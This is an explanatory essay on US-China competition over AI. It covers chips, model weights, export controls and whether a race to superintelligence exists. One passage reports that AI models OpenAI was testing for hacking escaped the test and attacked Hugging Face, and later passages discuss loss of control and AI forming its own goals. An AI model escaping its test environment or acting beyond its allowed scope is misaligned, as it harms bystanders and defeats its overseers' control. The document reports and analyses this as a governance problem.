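# State rivalry over AI: controlling its power, its failures and its effects on other countries

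## What states are competing to control

Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines that can do mental work, such as writing software or planning an experiment. Governments want the strongest AI because, like strong industry, it makes a country richer and better armed. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in building it, and each tries to stop the other from gaining a large lead. But AI systems also fail, sometimes in ways their makers did not foresee, and the people harmed may live in a country that had no say in building the system. States are therefore trying both to compete and to manage these dangers, and each effort interferes with the other.

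The word "superintelligence" now has two meanings. Researchers and AI companies were already using it, in lower case, for AI far more capable than people at almost all mental work. Then, on 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal agencies are now supposed to write "Super Intelligence" for all AI. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI".

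### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. It is a very large network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. To train the network, developers run an enormous number of examples through it (mostly text, for a language model), measure the error in each output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds, the weights hold grammar, facts, programming habits and much else that no engineer put there by hand. As a result, developers can test what a model does but understand its inner workings poorly, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, acknowledges.

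This arithmetic needs compute, or processing capacity, which comes mostly from specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models had been doubling every six months. Most chips, though, are used to run models rather than train them. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but customers ask for billions of answers, and Amazon's cloud division once estimated that answering made up 90 per cent of its AI workload. Developers have found that a model does better when it computes for longer before it answers. A country's stock of chips therefore limits which models it can train, how many copies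 it can run, and how much computing each copy can do on a problem.

Having enough chips to run AI models matters more now that the models work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A government that can run a hundred thousand agents at once has something like an extra workforce, while one with few chips can barely use the same model weights.

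Chips are the part of AI that states can most easily control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains that large installations are hard to hide, sellers can refuse buyers, and officials can count chips and work out how much computing they allow. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns. If any one of these companies stops shipping, buyers have few alternatives, which is why US export controls have targeted chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022.

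Weights are much harder to control. At one or two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, and the copy can cross a border over an ordinary internet connection. Companies with closed models keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model, so a thief has to break in. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, and after that nobody can recall it. Users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it without outside monitoring. Such models are often loosely called "open source", but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data.

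A state that controls chips has some control over how widely a rival can use stolen or downloaded weights, because the weights still need chips to run. But some specialised systems do impressive work with very little compute, and counting the chips in data centres does not help with those.

### Power, failures and effects on others

"Controlling AI" can mean three different things, and people in this debate often slide from one to another without noticing.

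A state may want the power that AI gives. In *AI Governance*, a chapter in Bullock, Chen and colleagues' *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe classes AI as a general purpose technology, like steam or electricity, with so many uses that a country which uses it well strengthens its economy and its armed forces at once. To get ahead, a state can build more. It can also practise denial, which means keeping chips, computing services, models or know-how from a rival.

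A state may want to control AI's failures, which range from wrong answers to what researchers call loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Beating a rival does not prevent these failures, because a country could outcompete every other for chips and still deploy a system that does not do what its operators intend.

A state may also want to control the effects of AI on people who had no part in the decision to build or use it. Economists call such effects externalities. If people are harmed, their government may have no vote in the country where the AI company is based and no inspector inside the company.

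An event in July 2026 shows that a state can gain AI power while its companies fail to control their models and harm outsiders. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that models the American company OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped the test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. In terms of power alone, this was good news for Washington, because an American company had models that could break into a working business by themselves. It was also a failure of control that harmed a bystander. The immediate damage was limited, but no law obliged OpenAI to disclose what had happened, and a hospital or power company in another country would have been in a worse position than Hugging Face. The gain in power and the loss of control had the same cause, since a less capable model would probably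 not have escaped.

### Who wants what in late 2026

The United States and China invest far more in AI than any other country, and together they outspend the rest of the world. Chatham House, a London policy institute, cites a projected $98 billion of AI investment in China for 2025 and $110 billion of private AI investment in the United States. The two figures are not fully comparable because the American one excludes public money.

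The leading American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly sell access to closed models, and the Trump administration wants them to move fast under few rules. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Chatham House, Washington sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty because it can regulate them at home whenever it likes.

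*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the heads of those companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council the same week that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments for shared rules. Roytburg also notes that rich companies can most easily meet heavy testing and verification requirements. This is a reason to discount their request somewhat, but not to ignore it. The administration has also been more conciliatory in its diplomacy than in its speeches. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a channel through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

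Chinese companies, by contrast, mostly publish their models' weights, and they are close behind the leading closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts released models on a common scale and measures how long ago a closed model first reached each score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla reports an average lag of about four months for open models. These figures compare only released models, and either side may have better unreleased ones.

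People are using the Chinese models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) reported that in the week to 22 November they handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens (fragments of words) on OpenRouter, or a little over half. OpenRouter is a platform that passes requests on to models from many companies. Its figures are weak evidence about the market as a whole, because they leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Google.

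Beijing presents this openness as a service to the world. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), from the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, makes this case. The newspaper's fuller version in Chinese, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), cites a ministry figure of more than 10 billion downloads and argues that open models bring advanced capabilities to developing countries at low cost. It adds that the delivery company Meituan trained a model with a trillion weights entirely on Chinese chips. If other companies can repeat this, it would weaken the hold that foreign suppliers have. In July 2026 China also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

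President Xi Jinping says that AI should stay "always under human control". Yet Chatham House judges that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. China can guard some weights while its companies give others away, because a company that publishes a finished model can still withhold its training methods and whatever it has not released.

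China's approach has won it some support in the West. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team tried to use closed American models to fight off the July attack, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. The US government is not firmly against open weights either. According to Mozilla, it debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

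The suppliers of chips and equipment mostly want to keep selling to both sides, and chip companies have been among the sharpest critics of export controls because they depend on Chinese business. These suppliers give their home governments leverage but also make them targets for pressure. China has answered the chip controls with export controls on raw materials for chipmaking. The United States has gathered partners into a grouping called Pax Silica, whose stated basis is a shared interest in secure supply chains. Chatham House contrasts this with the older transatlantic alliance's appeal to democratic principles. The big cloud companies, which rent out computing, are also suppliers. Industry estimates put their capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion.

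Most other states mainly use AI made by others. The European Union has an ambitious law, the AI Act, and €1 billion to implement it, but has been drifting from safety towards "competitiveness". The British government promised regulation, then focused on attracting American investment. Many developing countries care first about access to AI. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

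Open weights make such countries dependent in a somewhat different way. Developers in Singapore built Sea-Lion v4, a model for the languages of Southeast Asia, on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore already holds the model's files, so no foreign government can switch the model off, as it could a service on foreign servers. But Singapore still has to wait for Alibaba, or someone else, to publish a newer open model.

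### Governing side effects between rivals

In a chapter written in May 2022, Dafoe defines governance as shaping behaviour towards social goals through institutions, which include norms and customs as well as laws and agencies. Institutions are needed to deal with externalities. For example, a factory that pollutes a river has no reason of its own to stop, so a rule that makes it pay can leave society as a whole better off. AI produces new externalities, and institutions have to adapt to them.

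Dafoe turns this into a practical test. The first step is to find out who bears the side effects and over what territory. The second is to ask whether an existing body covers that territory and subject, represents the people concerned, understands the technology, can operate competently, and has enough influence to change anyone's incentives. For self-driving cars, a traffic-safety agency comes close. It would need new methods, for instance to deal with the chance that someone hacks a whole fleet at once, but the job extends what it already does. Existing agencies are much less suited to handling an AI agent from one country that damages a hospital in another, and Dafoe expects more trouble the worse the fit.

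Security competition between great powers is, in his view, among the hardest dynamics to govern. Scholars of international relations say the great powers live in anarchy, meaning only that no higher authority can make and enforce laws over them, so each state's last resort is force. Anarchy produces the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and both end up worse off. The institutions that could help would often have to be global, and at that scale states may not agree on what they want. Even agreement may not be enough, since the world still has thousands of nuclear warheads although practically everyone thinks nuclear war would be bad.

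Dafoe expects military AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons because dangerous uses of AI are harder to separate from beneficial ones, AI's civilian value is far greater, and the know-how is more widespread. Open-weight models lag the leading models only briefly, which supports the last point. He also conjectures that the contest may have no natural stopping point, and much depends on whether he is right. Once a state can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, its 300th warhead adds little, but more capable AI might keep adding to a state's power indefinitely.

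His account fits failures and side effects better than power. An externality is a by-product, but the United States withholds chips from China in order to slow China down. An institution that corrected this could make both sides better off only if the contest itself creates dangers that both would make concessions to avoid, such as a higher chance of catastrophe. Dafoe believes it does, but he warns that a world authority strong enough to end the rivalry could become a tyranny. Whether rivals would accept restraint to avoid those dangers depends on how much they think a lead in AI is worth and how long they expect one to last.

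## Is there a race, and must a state win it?

People who say that the United States and China are in an "AI race" may mean a build-up of weapons, a contest to grow rich from a new technology, or a sprint to build superintelligence first. The difference matters because a state has little reason to give up safety for a few months' lead unless the race has a finish line and a large prize for whoever crosses it first.

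### Arms races, technology races and security dilemmas

The political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race in 1979 as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time, caused by their rivalry and not by politics at home. The states must also be roughly equal in strength, and each must shape its foreign and defence policy largely around the other. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) reports that Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent and sometimes as much as 20 to 25. The British and German naval build-up before the First World War was an arms race in this sense. By this definition, a state that buys new technology to keep up with a rival is not in an arms race if its total military spending grows at the usual rate.

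A technology race is a contest to develop a technology and use it across the economy. Military power may follow, but later and less directly. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, and rose by only 7 per cent in Russia. Europe's share of world manufacturing went from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 per cent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. So the stakes can be enormous, but the industrial revolution had no end point at which one country won, and latecomers could still industrialise.

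A security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the idea in 1978. Scharre cites a good objection from another political scientist, Charles Glaser, that making a rival less safe is not obviously bad, since a frightened rival may hesitate to attack. The harm comes when the rival responds and both states end up in more danger, or in the same danger but poorer. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered from gas, and neither side gained much from it. A security dilemma can lead to an arms race, but it can also do harm when military budgets barely rise, for instance if each side rushes untested systems into service.

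### Is military AI an arms race?

Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions about comparable strength and closely linked policies, but do not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government, a research service, found about $5 billion for AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, or 0.7 per cent of a total of more than $700 billion. Scharre concluded that there was no AI arms race.

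Spending has grown quickly since then, from a small base. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon asked for roughly $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024 (evidently a narrower count than Bloomberg's). That is growth of about 31 per cent a year, which would be an arms race if the whole budget grew that fast. But to lift the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 per cent to 10 per cent, AI would have to add $35 billion in a single year, nearly twenty times the 2024 request. Military AI budgets may have risen a good deal since 2024, when the Pentagon figures end, but only a very large rise would change Scharre's verdict.

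US policy has moved towards racing. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), ordered AI to be integrated into various military systems on the grounds that "speed wins". He added that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

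Defence spending is also a worse test of whether there is a race in AI than it was for battleships. A company built the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a state could acquire similar abilities without its defence budget showing it. So Scharre's verdict probably still holds, but it is less useful for deciding whether there is a race than it was in 2021. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Wallace's definition does not rule out his view, because he is not talking only about military budgets.

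### The argument for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but reconstruct the case for it with care. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. A state races to AGI if its main aim in AI policy is to get there before anyone else. It then avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow down everyone else's. One can put the argument for doing this in four premises:

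1. AI will soon transform the power of states.
2. The first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
3. A state that races is more likely to be first.
4. A rival's victory would be worse than the extra risk that racing brings.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". An ordinary lead, even a valuable one, falls far short of that. The United States did not dominate the world even when it was the only country with atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949.

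Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps of his view and similar ones. In this account, AI becomes good enough to do AI research and builds better AI, which does the research faster still, leading to an intelligence explosion. Whoever enters this phase first pulls further ahead every month, and the leader's AI then designs weapons and runs factories. Aschenbrenner expects superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and perhaps thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, so that the advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". He thinks that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

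He is concerned about safety too, and argues that a comfortable lead would let a state slow down and make its AI safe, which it could not do if it were level with a rival. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI. This version of the argument is attractive because the race ends in an agreement.

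US officials tend to be briefer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (AI under Chinese control). In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb.

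But many officials do not seem to believe all four premises. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, as the White House's "AI czar", said that winning means that the world runs on American technology. That is a technology race, in which a country can fall behind and recover. The administration has also let Nvidia sell its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which makes little sense if a few months' lead decides everything. It would be a mistake to use the urgency of the race Aschenbrenner describes to justify policies for winning the one Sacks describes.

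### How fast would AI change the balance of power?

Most people in this debate accept that AI will make states more powerful but disagree about how soon. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have since fallen fast, and many experts now expect this within a decade.

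In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that armed forces will take a long time to turn clever AI into military power. If an AI system worked out how to make drone swarms very effective, someone would still have to build the factories, and soldiers would then have to learn to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and knowledge, and a better design would not make them agree.

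This is a good point about drones but a weaker one about hacking, because a hacking model needs no factory. The July attack on Hugging Face happened without anyone deciding to launch it. AI could therefore change some kinds of power almost at once and others, including most of what conquest requires, over decades.

### Would the advantage be decisive?

Fearon also denies that even very advanced AI would let one nuclear power dominate another. Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten to destroy the enemy's population. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement, so a weak state that has them can deter a strong one. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match, because the side that cares more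 about the outcome can outbid the other by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, however weak its other forces are.

To escape this, a state with better AI would need either a first strike that destroys practically all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at about the same time, and nobody can rehearse it on the real target. Even one surviving weapon can destroy a city, and an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all, if the attempts are independent.

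The attacker would do better to hack a command system that all the weapons share, because one success could then disable many of them. The defender can respond by isolating that system more thoroughly from outside networks. Blocking a nuclear attack is no easier, because a missile shield does not stop a bomb that agents smuggled in years ago. Russia is already developing a nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

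Fearon is sceptical of planning around superintelligence because nobody can define what it could do. Rendall and colleagues, though they oppose racing, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, for example, nobody could have imagined biological warfare with viruses. That is fair, but if we cannot say what superintelligence could do, we also cannot be confident that it would disarm a nuclear power.

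Even if Fearon is right, his argument applies only to states with nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, and most states have no nuclear weapons. He also accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. So a lead in AI could be very valuable without being decisive in Bostrom's sense.

### Would it last?

The answer depends mainly on how fast AI improves. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model, a Chinese one, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Suppose we could measure AI capability on a single scale. If capability doubles every year, a developer who is 93 days ahead has a system about 19 per cent better. If it doubles every month, the system is about eight times better. An intelligence explosion would therefore turn a small lead in capability into a large one, even if the gap in time stayed the same.

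The record so far suggests that, without an intelligence explosion, leads are short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites measurements in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson explain some of the ways knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that computes for longer before it answers, and said little about how it worked. But the release showed that the approach worked at scale, which had been competitors' main uncertainty. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1.

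Developers can also train one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Or a state can steal a model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level is enough to stop a powerful state's best efforts. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three.

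In some technologies, leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which depend on enormous factories and on skills that nobody can learn from a paper. AI is partly like this, since a thief who steals a model still needs chips to run it. A fast enough intelligence explosion might also leave the thief no time to catch up.

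An intelligence explosion might not be that fast. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the ultimate bottlenecks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an explosion would give a state a decisive advantage only if its people controlled the AI, and that people are more likely to lose control when each generation of AI quickly builds the next.

### Does racing help a state to come first?

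More money and fewer rules probably help a developer move faster, at least for a while. But being first depends on relative speed, and when the leader's discoveries leak to the follower within months, part of the leader's extra effort speeds up both.

The follower can also respond. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing exposes a state to three dangers: a rival may overtake it, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of AI. They find the first familiar from earlier arms races. At most one side can win, and it may not be the side that started the race. Aschenbrenner himself says that China would be "a formidable adversary" if its government mobilised for AGI, yet the policy he recommends might cause it to mobilise.

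The usual reply is that China will race anyway, so the United States can only lose by holding back. If that is true, the third premise is well supported. The reply is a claim about what China is doing and would do under other circumstances, and the evidence on it comes below.

### Is losing worse than the risk?

The fourth premise compares two dangers, and it helps to write the comparison down. Suppose that racing lowers the chance of a rival's victory by *r* and raises the chance of a catastrophe, such as loss of control, by *c*. Let *R* stand for how bad the rival's victory would be and *C* for how bad the catastrophe would be. Racing is then worthwhile only if

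*r* × *R* > *c* × *C*.

In an invented example, racing lowers the chance of a rival's victory by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5. Racing is then worthwhile only if the rival's victory would be more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a supporter of racing has to argue that a world under Chinese dominance would be more than a quarter as bad as extinction. Someone who expects permanent totalitarian rule might accept that, but someone who expects a richer and more overbearing version of today's China should not.

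Aschenbrenner would object that *c* might be negative, because a careful leader could spend its lead on safety. At present, though, the follower would probably catch up if the leader stopped for more than about three months. The leader would also have to want to stop, and Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Hegseth's instructions support this claim. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could defeat a dictator abroad but could also empower one at home.

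Some supporters of racing also argue that speed is compatible with safety because researchers learn to make advanced AI safe by studying it and, eventually, by using it for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models help. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it, so they get less done at every level of capability. Testing also loses much of its value if a state has already decided that it must continue even when a test goes badly.

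The comparison should also include the risk of war, which the formula leaves out. Nobody can count AI capability as spies once counted missiles, so each side might believe it was stronger and refuse to back down in a crisis. According to Rendall and colleagues, a race would also raise tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories. A state that thought it was about to lose for good might even attack first, whether or not it was right. The race could therefore start a war even if Fearon is entirely right about nuclear deterrence.

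### Could a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different argument for speed, which does not depend on who wins. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she says that the dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Full AGI might be 15 to 30 years away, and a shorter wait would give states fewer years in which to misjudge each other. She also thinks that once AGI arrives, it could make crises safer, for example by forecasting for each side how the other would interpret a blockade.

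Kreps assumes governments can observe roughly how capable their rivals' systems are, through published tests and the amount of compute in use. A secret race would be faster, but it would not give governments a clearer view of their rivals. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, takes the opposite view in the same collection. He thinks fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners, and he points out that the time for outside testing of new models has shrunk from months, in some cases, to days or weeks. Competition also gives states reasons to hide how capable their systems are.

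Haste shortens the period of uncertainty only if that period has an end. If AI keeps improving after AGI, as Dafoe conjectures it might, states will remain uncertain about each new level of capability, and haste will give them less time to adjust to it. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest as a case for openness.

### Is China racing?

There is little sign that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China, found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, and found no sign of a large state project to build it. Beijing's main aim was to get firms to use AI and so help the economy move beyond cheap exports.

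Later documents are similar. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 mentions AGI in a cautious phrase about exploring "development paths". China's top planning body compares AI to steam engines and electricity. The state has also not gathered the country's chips in one place for a giant training project, which would be hard to hide. In September 2026, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) still described officials as intent on widespread domestic use that they could monitor and steer.

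The head of the Chinese company Alibaba has called AGI its primary objective. Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* that by June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to catch up with the US in AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, writes that the Beijing company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may not reflect a change of policy, but it is some evidence that people near the top in Beijing are thinking about superintelligence.

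These developments make the claim that China is not racing somewhat weaker than it was in 2025, though it is still more likely than not to be true of the government. The claim also rests on fewer independent sources than it seems to. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely partly on his work, as do Rendall and colleagues.

The strongest evidence of a race to superintelligence is the conduct of American companies. OpenAI and Meta have said publicly that they are pursuing superintelligence, and the leading American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Under President Biden, officials who thought AGI might be close tried to keep China from getting it first, mainly by restricting its access to chips. The Trump administration has put more emphasis on selling American technology to the world.

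### Does the race story make itself true?

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the story of a race with China is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer sets out some of the history. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

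This explains why the story could spread so widely on so little evidence about China. It doesn't show that the story is false, since people can profit from saying true things. The more worrying claim is that the story could become true. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could itself encourage corner-cutting and conflict. Arbel and Tokson call this mechanism a manufactured security dilemma, in which each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which then invests more, and each round seems to confirm that the threat was real.

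There is only a little evidence that this has begun. The researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when Washington published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. But that is one person's remark, and if Beijing does start to race, American chip controls might explain it better than American speeches.

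### Two states that are both wrong

In a hypothetical case, two states of similar strength, A and B, are each building AI mainly to grow their economies, and each wrongly believes that the other is racing to superintelligence. Their military budgets are growing at the usual rate, so they are not in an arms race. They are in a technology race, because they compete to develop and use AI. Neither is yet racing to AGI, because coming first is not the main aim of either government. Reliable information about each other's aims could correct their mistaken beliefs.

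Then A drops its safety rules and cuts off B's supply of chips, purely as a precaution. This makes B less safe, which puts the two states in a security dilemma. B responds by starting a crash programme of its own. A's spies report it, and the officials who warned about B appear to have been right all along. The two states are now really racing, so better intelligence would only confirm their fears.

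Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give rough values for the outcomes of racing and holding back. A state gets 3 if both hold back or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. On these numbers, racing never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the other side races. If there is a 20 per cent chance that state B will race, whatever state A does, A can expect 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing. But if A's own racing would raise that chance to 80 per cent, racing is worth only 1.4, and A should hold back. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on whether a rival responds to what a state does.

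It is hard to judge whether states are racing, because it is hard to tell a country's companies from its government. An official in Beijing can read that American companies want to build superintelligence and that Washington wants "global dominance", and reasonably conclude that the United States is racing. An official in Washington can read about Zhipu's self-training model and conclude the same about China. Both officials could be right about the companies but wrong about the governments.

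## Controls on chips, computing services and models

The United States has tried to keep its lead in AI mainly through export controls, which ban companies from selling certain goods abroad or require them to get a licence first. In October 2026 China proposed controls on its own AI technology, so both countries are now trying to keep AI technology from their rivals.

To deny a rival a technology, a state restricts sales of something the rival needs and cannot soon make or buy elsewhere. It then has to close the routes around the restriction, which takes much longer because the rival still wants the goods and companies still want to sell them. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy a chip may buy a slightly weaker one that the rules allow. It may also buy the chip through a subsidiary in another country, smuggle it, rent time on it abroad, or pay a foreign factory to make a chip the company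 designed itself. American officials have spent four years closing these routes, usually one at a time.

Controls also become less effective over time. The better they work, the more the rival will spend on a substitute for the restricted technology, and once it has one, the controls achieve little.

### US controls from October 2022 to early 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one on how fast a chip calculates and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. To keep selling to China, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the department dropped the limit on data exchange, so these chips needed licences too. It also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. But the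 H800s already in China stayed there, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

President Biden's administration issued a much broader rule in January 2025, days before he left office. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models to a worldwide licensing system for chips. Industry and allied governments protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

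In September 2025 the department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, so that a company could not escape the blacklist by buying through a subsidiary. Six weeks later it suspended this change until 9 November 2026, unless officials chose to prolong the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

The clearest loosening came in January 2026, for Nvidia's H200, a capable chip though no longer the company's best. Until then, US officials presumed they would refuse a licence to sell it to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. One condition caps a seller's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau at half the number it ships to users in the United States. Another requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers so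 that banned companies cannot use the chips remotely.

One argument for these sales is that they help the controls last. A Chinese company that can buy American chips has less reason to fund the development of Chinese ones, and a country that depends on American chips is easier to pressure later. But in the meantime, China can use the chips to train better models.

### The US rule of November 2026

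Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips that they could not buy. The Commerce Department had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's chips and let a customer in Beijing use them.

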